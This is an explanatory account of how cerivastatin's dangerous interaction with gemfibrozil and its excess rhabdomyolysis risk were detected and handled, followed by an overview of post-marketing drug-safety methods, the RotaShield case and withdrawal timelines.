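The liver breaks down cerivastatin with two enzymes, CYP3A4 and CYP2C8. Bayer had tested two medicines that block CYP3A4, and they raised cerivastatin levels by only 40% to 50%, possibly because CYP2C8 broke down more of the drug. Those results were reassuring only about drugs that don't block CYP2C8. Gemfibrozil blocks both CYP2C8 and a protein that carries statins from the blood into the liver. Bayer's label gave results for nine other medicines, including an antacid and a heart drug, but not for gemfibrozil.

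Backman, Kyrklund and colleagues (2002), in *Gemfibrozil greatly increases plasma concentrations of cerivastatin*, measured the effect in ten healthy volunteers. Each volunteer took gemfibrozil twice a day for three days and, in a separate period, a placebo. On the third day of each period they took a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin, and the researchers measured its level in their blood over the next 24 hours. Comparing each person's results with and without gemfibrozil removed most of the effect of differences between people, so ten volunteers were enough.

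The researchers calculated each volunteer's total exposure, the area under a graph of blood concentration against time. With gemfibrozil, exposure averaged 559% of its level on placebo, and individual results ranged from 138% to 995%. Psaty and colleagues wrote that exposure increased "by" 559%, but the original paper shows that it rose to 559%, an increase of 459%. Kyrklund (2004), in *Effects of gemfibrozil and rifampicin on the pharmacokinetics of HMG-CoA reductase inhibitors*, a thesis by one of the researchers, confirms this reading. Psaty and colleagues nevertheless worked out the equivalent dose correctly:

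$$0.3\text{ mg}\times 5.59\approx 1.7\text{ mg}$$

The average volunteer on the 0.3 mg dose had about as much cerivastatin in the blood as someone taking 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest dose the FDA approved. That equivalent dose would have been about 2.0 mg if exposure had risen by 559%. The most affected volunteer had the equivalent of about 3 mg.

The blood tests also showed that the level of a breakdown product made mainly by CYP2C8 fell to 22% of normal, which suggests that the cause was gemfibrozil largely blocking that route. Kyrklund found no statistically significant rise in CK after the single dose, so the study revealed the danger without detectably injuring the volunteers.

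Gemfibrozil also roughly tripled exposure to the active forms of simvastatin and lovastatin, and doubled exposure to pravastatin. Kyrklund compared these increases with rhabdomyolysis cases reported to the FDA. The more gemfibrozil raised a statin's level, the larger the share of that statin's cases that also involved gemfibrozil. The comparison covered only a handful of statins, and some may have been prescribed with gemfibrozil more often than others. Gemfibrozil can also damage muscle by itself, so higher statin levels may not explain the whole effect.

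### The first six American cases

Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States on 18 February 1998. By 28 May it had received seven reports of patients with rhabdomyolysis or very high CK levels. Six of the patients were apparently American, and five of them had also taken gemfibrozil. In the American reports that gave a date, patients had taken cerivastatin for no more than about four weeks.

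A company document estimated that 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil. If gemfibrozil made no difference to the risk, each case would have a 1.5% chance of involving it. Any one of the six patients could be the exception, so the chance that exactly five had taken gemfibrozil is

$$6\times 0.015^5\times 0.985\approx 4.5\times 10^{-9}$$

or about 1 in 220 million. The conclusion does not depend on the precise figure of 1.5%. If 10% of users had taken gemfibrozil, the chance would still be only about 1 in 18,500.

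For another comparison, Psaty and colleagues assumed that cerivastatin carried the same low risk as statins in long trials and that gemfibrozil added no risk. About 25 million Americans would then have had to take cerivastatin for three months to produce five cases in people on both drugs. Doctors wrote about 3,100 new prescriptions for cerivastatin in the first four weeks after launch.

These calculations show that the combination was dangerous, but Bayer could have replied that gemfibrozil was dangerous with every statin. In a later study, adding a fibrate to other statins multiplied the risk by about 14. If the same had been true of cerivastatin, about 18% of its cases would have involved gemfibrozil, and the chance of finding it in at least five of six cases would have been roughly 1 in 1,200. Doctors may have been more likely to report cases involving a combination they already distrusted,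 but the cluster was still good evidence that cerivastatin interacted unusually strongly with gemfibrozil, and certainly enough to justify a study in ten volunteers.

### A relative reporting rate of 65

Cerivastatin was also more dangerous than other statins when patients took it alone, though this was harder to see. Between January 1990 and March 2002, the FDA received 3,339 reports of rhabdomyolysis in people taking statins. Cerivastatin accounted for 1,899 of them, or 57%, but only about 2% of American statin prescriptions over roughly the same period.

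The relative reporting rate is the number of reports per prescription for one drug divided by the same figure for comparison drugs. The other statins had 43% of the reports and 98% of the prescriptions, so the rate for cerivastatin was

$$\frac{0.57/0.02}{0.43/0.98}\approx 65$$

Simply dividing 57% by 2% gives about 28, which is too low because it compares cerivastatin with a group that includes cerivastatin.

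The ratio of 65 may overstate the difference in risk. The count includes reports made after the withdrawal, when publicity and lawsuits may have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. It also includes patients who took gemfibrozil. FDA scientists partly avoided the first problem by counting only deaths reported before 26 June 2001. They found 31 deaths in 9.8 million prescriptions for cerivastatin and 42 in 474 million for the other statins, a ratio of 36. When they left out patients on gemfibrozil, the reported death rate was still 10 to 50 times as high as for other statins. Differences in reporting can easily double or triple a ratio, but are unlikely to explain one this large.

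### What Bayer knew and what it published

Much of the evidence about Bayer comes from a lawsuit in Texas. As Marwick (2003) reported in *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin*, the case forced the company to release confidential documents about the drug for the first time. Psaty and colleagues used the trial exhibits to compare what Bayer knew with what doctors could have known:

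| Date | Public information | Information inside Bayer |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | – | Five of the first six US patients had taken gemfibrozil |
| July 1998 | Bayer adds rhabdomyolysis to the label's warnings | – |
| March–April 1999 | A journal receives or prints the first case report on the combination | The "overwhelming majority" of reports involve gemfibrozil |
| May 1999 | FDA approves 0.4 mg; Bayer strengthens the gemfibrozil warning | – |
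| July–August 1999 | – | The 1.6 mg trial finds severe CK rises in about 12% of patients; a committee decides not to publish |
| December 1999 | Bayer announces a contraindication for gemfibrozil | An analysis puts the risk of cerivastatin alone at ten times that of other statins |
| March 2000 | – | Company scientists report that cerivastatin alone "substantially elevates risk" |
| July 2000 | FDA approves 0.8 mg | – |
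| April 2001 | Bayer adds a 0.4 mg starting dose to the label | Bayer's own interaction study finds a two- to sevenfold rise in exposure |
| August 2001 | Bayer withdraws the drug in the US | – |

Bayer partly disclosed the gemfibrozil cases in its 1998 label, which advised doctors to generally avoid combining statins with fibrates and said that most of the reported rhabdomyolysis cases had involved gemfibrozil. But the company took more than 18 months from the first cluster of cases to tell doctors never to combine cerivastatin with gemfibrozil. It did not plan a study of the interaction until December 1999, and it never published the result. Company minutes recorded that result in April 2001, but the label Bayer printed the next month still said that the potential for a clinically relevant interaction had "not been assessed in clinical trials".

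Doctors had much less information about cerivastatin taken alone. The 1.6 mg trial was relevant to them, even though they couldn't prescribe that dose, because it suggested that 0.8 mg left little margin for safety. Bayer applied to sell the 0.8 mg dose seven weeks after the committee decided not to publish the trial.

In 2000 company scientists compared confirmed American cases reported between October 1999 and mid-May 2000, when the highest approved dose of cerivastatin was 0.4 mg. Among patients on a single drug, the reporting rate for cerivastatin was 20 times that for atorvastatin (confidence interval 11 to 38). Among patients also taking gemfibrozil, it was 855 times as high, but this figure rests on only one atorvastatin case. Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer had given this analysis to doctors, patients or regulators.

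FDA staff could have made this comparison themselves, because Bayer's scientists had used reports from the agency's own database. But they could not have reconstructed the 1.6 mg trial, whose results belonged to Bayer.

### An independent check from insurance records

David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had studied troglitazone and rofecoxib, led a study that used insurance claims instead of doctors' voluntary reports. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004) followed 252,460 people in 11 American health plans from 1998 to mid-2001. The researchers found 24 patients who were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis during treatment.

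| Treatment | Cases per 10,000 person-years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone | 0.44 (0.20–0.84) |
| Cerivastatin alone | 5.34 (1.46–13.68) |
| One of the other three statins with a fibrate | 5.98 (0.72–216.0) |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 1,035 (389–2,117) |

Patients on cerivastatin alone developed rhabdomyolysis about 12 times as often as patients on the other statins. Among those who also took a fibrate, about one in ten developed it per year of treatment. Neither estimate is precise, because the widths of the confidence intervals imply only about four cases on cerivastatin alone and six on the combination. But even the lowest plausible rate for the combination is about 4% a year.

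The study supports Bayer's internal analysis of December 1999, which also found roughly a tenfold difference between cerivastatin alone and other statins. The absolute rates in Bayer's analysis were much lower, at 2 to 6 cases per 100,000 patient-years for cerivastatin, compared with 53 in the insurance records. Under-reporting would produce this pattern, because if doctors report a tenth of cases for every statin, all the rates are ten times too low but the ratio between them is still correct.

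The insurance figures also show that rhabdomyolysis was common among patients taking cerivastatin with a fibrate. By the rule of three, a group of about 30 such patients followed for a year would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If an approval trial had enrolled 3,000 typical users for a year, about 45 would have been on gemfibrozil, and four or five of those would have developed rhabdomyolysis. The trial would very likely have detected these cases, unlike troglitazone's liver failures, which were too rare for a trial of that size to detect reliably.

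These rates also allow a rough estimate of the total number of cases. If each of the 9.8 million American prescriptions covered one month, patients took cerivastatin for about 820,000 person-years. With gemfibrozil taken alongside it for 1.5% of that time, the expected number of hospitalised cases is about 1,700, three-quarters of them from the combination. If each prescription covered three months, the total would be about 5,000. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cases by 2001, which is hard to reconcile with these rates unless it includes other countries or much milder injuries.

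### Bayer's reply

Bayer's lawyer, Joseph Piorkowski, published a response in *JAMA* alongside the review by Psaty and colleagues. He called the company's conduct "responsible, appropriate and consistently motivated by concern" for patients. He argued that muscle damage was a known risk of all statins and that the FDA's surveillance had worked, according to a Los Angeles Times article that the campaign group CBG Network reprinted as *Bayer Held Back on Drug Dangers* (2004). Bayer itself said that it had kept the agency fully informed and that an FDA audit of its practices had found no deficiencies.

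Piorkowski also questioned the reviewers' objectivity. All four had been paid experts for people suing Bayer, which they disclosed in the paper. They wrote that they had used only public documents and that the lawyers had not paid them to write the article. Psaty had also advised Bayer in 2001 about another drug. The reviewers' work for the plaintiffs is a reason to be cautious about how they selected and interpreted documents, especially since trial exhibits are a sample chosen for a legal dispute. It does not affect the probability calculation or the insurance study, which anyone can check separately.

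Piorkowski argued that the best analysis available while cerivastatin was on sale had found danger only when patients combined it with a fibrate. Harder reports in *Dangerous Practices* that this analysis was an unpublished company study. Psaty and colleagues considered it nearly uninformative. It counted milder muscle problems along with rhabdomyolysis, did not identify deaths and included too few patients to detect a real difference. Its failure to find a difference was therefore weak evidence against the company's own analysis of reports.

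Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, defended the timing in an article that Bayer submitted to the journal. He argued that doctors' reports are too piecemeal to compare drugs reliably, and that Bayer acted promptly once rigorous studies showed an unacceptable risk. His caution about the reports has some support, because one FDA analysis found a reporting rate for cerivastatin alone 59 times that for atorvastatin, while the insurance records showed a 12-fold difference between cerivastatin and other statins. But both sources showed a much higher rate for cerivastatin, and patients had five other statins to choose from, so Bayer could have stopped selling the drug on uncertain evidence without depriving many people of treatment.

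The dispute about what Bayer told the FDA was still open in late 2004. The head of the agency's drug centre said he was reading the allegations in such detail for the first time and that criminal investigators would examine them. A spokesperson thought the FDA had received everything it should have. By January 2007 Bayer had settled 3,067 claims for about $1.15 billion, according to a hearing transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *In re* (2007). It had admitted no liability in the earlier settlements.

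Having the evidence did not always make regulators act faster. The German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm (2001) reports that Bayer gave new risk data to the British authority in June 2001 and the responsible European committee received them on 27 June. No national regulator in Europe demanded a withdrawal before Bayer acted in August.

### What an early interaction study would have changed

Psaty and colleagues argued that Bayer could have tested the interaction within weeks of the first cluster. This is plausible, because the study by Backman's team needed only ten volunteers and two three-day courses of pills with a gap between them. If Bayer had started in June 1998, it could have had an answer that year and announced the contraindication about a year earlier than it did. From March 1999 to February 2000, there were 111 confirmed cases in people taking both drugs. An earlier contraindication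 could have prevented many of them, but only if doctors had followed it.

There is reason to doubt that they would have. Patients on both drugs made up 70% of confirmed cases in the six months around the contraindication, and 62% (34 of 55) in the five months after that. The cases are too few to rule out a substantial fall in prescriptions for the combination, but they show that many doctors continued to prescribe it. *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)*, Bayer's letter announcing the withdrawal (Mac Carthy, 2001), gave this continued use as the reason for stopping sales.

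The result might have mattered more in decisions about the dose. With a measured, nearly sixfold rise, Bayer and the FDA would have known that a patient taking gemfibrozil with the new 0.4 mg tablet would have the blood levels expected from about 2.2 mg, or about 4.5 mg with the 0.8 mg tablet if the same multiple applied. By August 1999 Bayer also knew that 1.6 mg caused severe CK rises in about one patient in eight. Together, the two results would have been grounds to expect frequent muscle damage from the combination even at the original 0.3 mg dose. On that basis, the FDA could have refused the higher doses or demanded stricter controls than a sentence on the label.

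An interaction study before launch would have been better still, since doctors already knew that combining gemfibrozil with lovastatin was risky. It would have protected the first patients too, because doctors would have learned from the start to avoid prescribing cerivastatin with gemfibrozil.

No study of cerivastatin taken with gemfibrozil could have revealed the danger of cerivastatin alone. Of the 31 Americans whose deaths the FDA had counted, 19 were not known to have taken gemfibrozil. Strom suggested that the drug would probably have stayed on the market if Bayer had been able to stop its use with fibrates, and that prediction may be right despite those deaths. Bayer at first kept selling cerivastatin in Japan, where doctors used neither gemfibrozil nor the 0.8 mg dose, according to California Healthline's *Bayer Voluntarily Withdraws Statin After 31 Deaths*. It later withdrew the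 drug there too.

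## How harms are detected once a drug is on sale

Doctors' reports gave the first evidence that cerivastatin was unusually dangerous, and insurance records later confirmed it. Regulators still depend mainly on reports and health records like these. Anyone who suspects that a drug has caused harm can report it, so reports can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for. They cannot show how often the harm occurs, which regulators can estimate from health records, usually after someone has decided which harm to look for.

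### From a doctor's suspicion to a database

Suppose a Swiss hospital admits a woman with liver failure, and her doctor suspects a pill she started last month. Swiss law requires the doctor to report a reaction this serious. The doctor fills in an online form, which must at least describe the patient, the person reporting, the drug and the reaction. Staff at the regulator, Swissmedic, give the reaction a standard term from an international medical dictionary so a computer can count cases together even when doctors describe them in different words. In the European Union patients can report too, and EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks them to report even if they are unsure the medicine was responsible.

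Most cases are never reported to the authorities. The doctor may blame a virus, or suspect the drug but not report the case. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. Graham's suggestion that doctors might be reporting as few as a tenth of troglitazone's adverse events was in line with these figures.

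Reporting varies too much for a single correction factor to work for every drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin. Doctors had reported only 4% of those episodes. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, measured underreporting at four Swiss hospitals that had been sending Swissmedic about 18 reports a year. The researchers used diagnostic codes to find admissions that a drug had probably caused, read 814 patient records and confirmed 200 cases. They estimated that the hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year, so doctors had been reporting fewer than 4% of them. More than a quarter of the 200 cases were poisonings,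 which some doctors may not think of as adverse reactions. Excluding poisonings would raise the share reported to only about 5%.

The researchers took about eight minutes to compile a report. People read the discharge letters in this study, but the researchers expect language models to take over much of the work by finding the suspected drug in the text. Automating this would recover suspicions that doctors had written down but not reported. It would not have helped with rofecoxib, because hospitals would not have coded the heart attacks it caused as drug reactions.

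Many of the reports that do arrive are incomplete. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, examined 269,763 reports about diabetes drugs in the FDA's database. Half lacked the date of the reaction, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the patient fell ill before starting the drug. Almost half lacked the patient's age. Reports of serious reactions were more complete, but 39% of them still lacked the reaction date.

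The same case can also appear more than once, for instance if both the patient and the doctor report it. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* (2026) discarded 3.4 million of 21.6 million FDA records as duplicates.

The FDA began replacing its reporting databases on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from drugs to pet food. The FDA says the new system, AEMS, will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. It will also include AI tools for digitising reports and removing personal details. Outsiders should be able to spot a cluster of reports up to three months sooner, but the system will still miss cases that doctors never report.

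### Publicity and the unknown number of users

Doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have recently read about. In a paper on liver injury, the FDA (2000) listed media interest, the severity of the event and the time since the drug's launch among the influences on reporting. Researchers use the term "notoriety effect" for the rise in reports after a harm is publicised. Publicity can also increase reports about similar drugs, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2025) calls the spillover effect. Even without publicity, reports often rise just after a launch and then decline.

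To turn reports into a rate, regulators also need to know how many people took the drug, but a database of reports omits those who took it and stayed well. Sales figures are only a rough substitute, because a company knows how many packs it shipped but not how many patients took the pills or for how long.

Judging case by case whether a drug caused harm is also unreliable. In a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, investigators who did not know which patients were taking it attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo, according to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (2026).

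### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis avoids the need for a number of users. Analysts check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all other drugs' reports. Here are some invented figures for a drug X and pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas:

| | Pancreatitis | Any other reaction | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 160 | 200 |
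| All other drugs | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{40/200}{5{,}000/100{,}000}=\frac{0.20}{0.05}=4$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, the number of pancreatitis reports divided by the number of other reports:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{40/160}{5{,}000/95{,}000}=4.75$$

The two measures are nearly equal when the reaction is a small share of each drug's reports. They differ here because pancreatitis makes up a fifth of the reports for drug X.

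*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a drug-event pair: a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Under-reporting can delay the third report. If a drug has injured 50 people and doctors have a 6% chance of reporting each case, the chance of three or more reports is about 58%.

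Ratios based on very few reports are unstable. Suppose that drug Y is so rarely used that analysts would expect only 0.02 reports of pancreatitis. One report, which could easily be a coincidence, is 50 times the expected number. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that a pair is unremarkable and move away from it as reports accumulate. A simple version, used in *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors*, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number. For drug Y this gives

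$$\frac{1+0.5}{0.02+0.5}\approx 2.9$$

If a drug had 100 reports where analysts expected 2, the raw ratio would also be 50, but the adjusted ratio would still be about 40. The adjustment prevents many false alarms, but a real and very rare harm takes longer to stand out.

A PRR of 4 does not mean that drug X quadruples the risk of pancreatitis. Suppose a television programme about nausea prompts 800 more reports on drug X, none involving pancreatitis. Pancreatitis now makes up 40 of 1,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 4 to 0.8, although no patient's risk has changed. The PRR can also be too low if another drug, well known for causing pancreatitis, inflates the comparison figure. The relative reporting rate for cerivastatin was more informative because it divided reports by prescriptions.

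The ratio also doesn't establish a cause. If drug X treats diabetes, its users may have more pancreatitis because of the disease. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies nevertheless present these ratios as risks, or use them to rank drugs by safety. They want researchers to read the individual case descriptions before drawing conclusions, but the FDA's public files omit the descriptions for privacy reasons. A recent checklist, READUS-PV, is meant to get researchers to report their methods more fully. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) welcomes the checklist but calls its value in reducing false positives speculative.

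### Searching health records

Researchers can calculate rates of harm from insurance and hospital records because these include people who took a drug and came to no harm. In a cohort study, they identify people who took the drug and people who did not, and compare how many in each group fall ill. Graham's study of cerivastatin worked this way. In a case-control study, they start with people who have the illness, choose similar people without it, and compare how many in each group had taken the drug. Case-control studies suit rare illnesses because researchers can collect cases from every hospital in a region. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, a cohort of 50,000 users would contain only about five cases.

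In both designs, the reason for a prescription can distort the result. Suppose a new painkiller has a reputation for being gentle on the stomach, and doctors prefer it for patients who have had ulcers. Each year 2% of people with a past ulcer have a stomach bleed, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. If half of the new drug's users have had an ulcer, but only a tenth of the old drug's users, the yearly rates will be

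$$0.5\times 2\%+0.5\times 0.2\%=1.1\%$$

$$0.1\times 2\%+0.9\times 0.2\%=0.38\%$$

The new drug appears to nearly triple the risk of bleeding even if neither drug has any effect on the stomach. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Comparing patients with past ulcers only with each other would remove it, if the records show who has had one. Researchers also try to limit this bias by comparing drugs that doctors prescribe for the same condition. Some bias usually remains, so a relative risk of 1.3 from records is much less convincing than one of 12.

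The records contain errors because hospitals and clinics create them mainly to get paid. The FDA noted in 2000 that many insurance claims for seizures turn out, when checked, to be for fainting, and that most claims databases miss events that do not put the patient in hospital. Registries provide better information but cover fewer people. They enrol patients before anyone knows the outcome, for instance women who have taken a drug during pregnancy but have not yet given birth.

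In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a national system for searching health records. The agency began with a pilot, Mini-Sentinel, and launched the full Sentinel system in 2016. Insurers and health-care organisations keep their records on their own computers. The FDA sends each one the same program, and they run it and return mostly summary counts. This lets the agency study many millions of people without collecting all their records in one place. Sentinel studies have the usual weaknesses of research based on health records, including confounding by indication. Someone also generally has to choose the drug and the harm before running a search.

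### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

Regulators want to check a new drug's records every month, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, as with the pooled rofecoxib trials. If a drug does nothing, ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and fifty checks give about 32%.

Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold that allows for all the looks together. One version uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a harmful drug than a harmless one. Suppose researchers want to detect a tripling of some illness. If they would expect $\mu$ cases by now without the drug, and have seen $c$, the ratio is

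$$L=3^{c}e^{-2\mu}$$

Each case triples $L$, and time without cases reduces it. The researchers raise an alarm if $L$ ever reaches 20.

If the drug is harmless, $L$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler gains nothing on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the researchers check the data.

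Suppose two cases are expected after four months. Six cases would give $L\approx 13$, and seven would give $L\approx 40$, so the alarm needs seven. A conventional test done only once, at four months, would have needed six. Checking every month therefore requires one more case, but it might have let the researchers catch a large effect in the second month.

Researchers often use a version that does not require choosing a multiple, such as a tripling, in advance. All versions depend on the expected number being right. If the illness is twice as common as the researchers assume, a harmless drug will eventually set off the alarm. The 5% limit applies to each drug and harm separately, so monitoring 100 pairs in which the drug does not cause the harm could produce about five false alarms.

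### The rotavirus vaccine

On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into the next. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the label listed intussusception as a possible reaction and government advisers asked for monitoring, so doctors knew what to look for from the start.

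By 7 July 1999 the national vaccine-reporting system had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published that month, compared them with the number expected by chance. The maker estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Intussusception normally affected about 51 in 100,000 infants a year, so the number of cases expected in the week after a dose was

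$$1{,}500{,}000\times\frac{1}{52}\times\frac{51}{100{,}000}\approx 15$$

Only 11 of the reported cases met the same conditions (vaccination before June and illness within a week), so by a simple count there was no excess.

CDC staff were suspicious anyway, because they knew that doctors leave many cases unreported. Doctors had reported only four cases after all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004). The timing also raised suspicion, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. However, doctors are more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that follows it quickly, which could explain some of this clustering. The CDC therefore needed evidence that did not depend on reports.

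In health records from a large Californian health plan, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. But the rate after vaccination was based on a single case, and the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292, based on three cases.

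The CDC acknowledged that none of this evidence was conclusive, but on 16 July 1999, less than eleven months after the vaccine was licensed, it recommended suspending its use. Rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the United States, so infants would lose little protection during a pause, and the CDC expected better data before the season began.

Reports then increased sharply. By the end of December the system had received 112, all about infants who fell ill before mid-August. Most of the additional reports were probably of cases that occurred before the CDC's announcement but were reported because of the publicity, a large notoriety effect. Zanardi, Haber and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine*, confirmed 98 cases. Of these, 60 began within a week of vaccination, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance.

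The case-control study avoided the reporting problem by searching hospital records in 19 states. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age from the same birth hospitals. Among the sick infants 74 had received the vaccine, and among the healthy ones 226. Ignoring the matching, the odds ratio is

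$$\frac{74/355}{226/1{,}537}\approx 1.4$$

This looks modest because it includes vaccinations given at any time before the illness. When the researchers looked only at days 3 to 14 after the first dose, the odds ratio was 21.7 (confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). For an illness this rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Counting all vaccinated time together could have made a large but brief rise in risk look small.

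The team also found that, among the infants who fell ill, the rate in those days was 29 times the rate at other times. Fixed differences between infants, such as sex or family background, cannot explain that result.

In the letter *Intussusception and an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, Miller, Nakagomi and colleagues (2001) objected that the data showed only that cases clustered in time. If the vaccine merely brought forward cases that would have happened later, it would not increase the total, but vaccinated infants would have unusually few cases in the following months. A separate cohort study instead found that vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had the same risk from three weeks after a dose, which is evidence against this explanation.

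The maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that it caused one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. By some estimates, liver failure from troglitazone was about as rare, yet RotaShield was in use for less than a third as long.

The harm was easy to detect because intussusception is distinctive, an X-ray can confirm it, and it followed the vaccine within days. Iskander and colleagues contrast it with paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, which occurred about once in a million doses, and with illnesses that develop slowly. When newer rotavirus vaccines came into use, researchers could search for the same harm directly. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, they used Mini-Sentinel to find possible cases from diagnostic codes at three health plans,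 then read the medical records to confirm them.

### Which method finds which harm

How often and when a harm occurs largely determines which method is likely to find it. If the harm affects only a subgroup, it also matters whether anyone recorded the trait that puts those people at risk.

| Method | Rare and distinctive | Common | Delayed | Confined to a subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Good; a few cases can be enough | Poor; doctors blame ordinary illness | Poor; doctors may not connect the illness with an old prescription | Good if reports include the trait, as with gemfibrozil |
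| Disproportionality analysis | Good after about three reports | Weak; the reaction is already common in reports on other drugs | Weak, unless the illness is distinctive | Possible, but many reports lack details such as age |
| Cohort study in records | Needs a very large database | Good if the groups are comparable | Possible if patients stay in the database for years | Good if the subgroup is large enough |
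| Case-control study | Good; researchers start from the cases | Good if the groups are comparable | Possible if old prescription records survive | Needs enough cases within the subgroup |
| Sequential testing of records | Slow, because cases are few | Fast if the expected rate is right | Little advantage until cases appear | Possible if researchers track the subgroup separately |
| Registry | Usually too small | Good if it has a comparison group | Good if follow-up is long | Good for the group it enrols, such as pregnant women |

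## How long detection and withdrawal take

The delay between a harmful drug's launch and its withdrawal has three parts: the time it takes to notice the harm, to gather convincing evidence of it, and to act on that evidence. The RotaShield vaccine was withdrawn about 14 months after launch, but most withdrawn drugs have stayed on sale for years.

### Three intervals for four drugs

| Drug and launch | Launch to first signal | Signal to convincing evidence | Evidence to withdrawal | Longest interval |
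|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (West Germany, October 1957) | 4 years 1 month (15 November 1961: Lenz warns the maker) | 5 days (20 November 1961: Lenz tells a meeting of paediatricians) | At most 10 days (late November 1961) | Launch to signal |
| Troglitazone (US, March 1997) | 7 months (10 October 1997: the maker tells the FDA of deaths) | 7 weeks (1 December 1997: British officials judge that the risks outweigh the benefits) | 2 years 4 months (21 March 2000) | Evidence to withdrawal |
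| Rofecoxib (US, May 1999) | About 10 months (spring 2000: VIGOR results) | About 2 years (April 2002: pooled placebo-controlled trials clearly show a risk) | 2 years 5 months (30 September 2004) | Evidence to withdrawal |
| Cerivastatin (US, February 1998) | 3 months (28 May 1998: five of the first six American patients had taken gemfibrozil) | About 18 months (December 1999: Bayer's analysis finds a tenfold risk without gemfibrozil) | About 20 months (8 August 2001) | Evidence to withdrawal, narrowly |

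The date when the evidence became convincing is a matter of judgement, and changing it can change which interval is longest. If the case against troglitazone became convincing only in March 1999, when Graham presented his estimate of liver failures, the second interval was 17 months and the third 12. Merck's defenders could date the convincing evidence on rofecoxib to the APPROVe trial in September 2004. On that view, researchers needed four and a half years to settle the question, and Merck then acted within about a week. The date for cerivastatin is also debatable, because doctors could not see Bayer's internal analysis.

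The first interval depends less on such judgements. All three later drugs produced a signal within a year of launch, and roughly four-fifths or more of their time on sale came after it. Troglitazone's trials had recorded two cases of jaundice before launch, so its first interval was arguably zero. The later delay led to deaths. The FDA confirmed most of the drug's liver-failure deaths after British sales had ended.

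How long a drug stays on the market also seems to depend on the kind of harm it causes. Senior lists seven drugs that the FDA approved in 1997 and that later left the American market for safety reasons. The blood-pressure drug mibefradil, which caused fatal disturbances of heart rhythm, and the painkiller bromfenac, which caused liver failure, each lasted less than a year after approval. The weight-loss drug sibutramine, which raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, lasted almost 13 years. Heart attacks and strokes are common, which may have hidden the drug's effect, as it did with rofecoxib. However, seven drugs are too few to establish a pattern.

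### The record of 462 withdrawals

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for withdrawals up to 2013. They recorded the years of each product's launch, the first published report of the harm, and the first withdrawal in any country. They did not try to date when the evidence became convincing, so their figures combine the second and third intervals.

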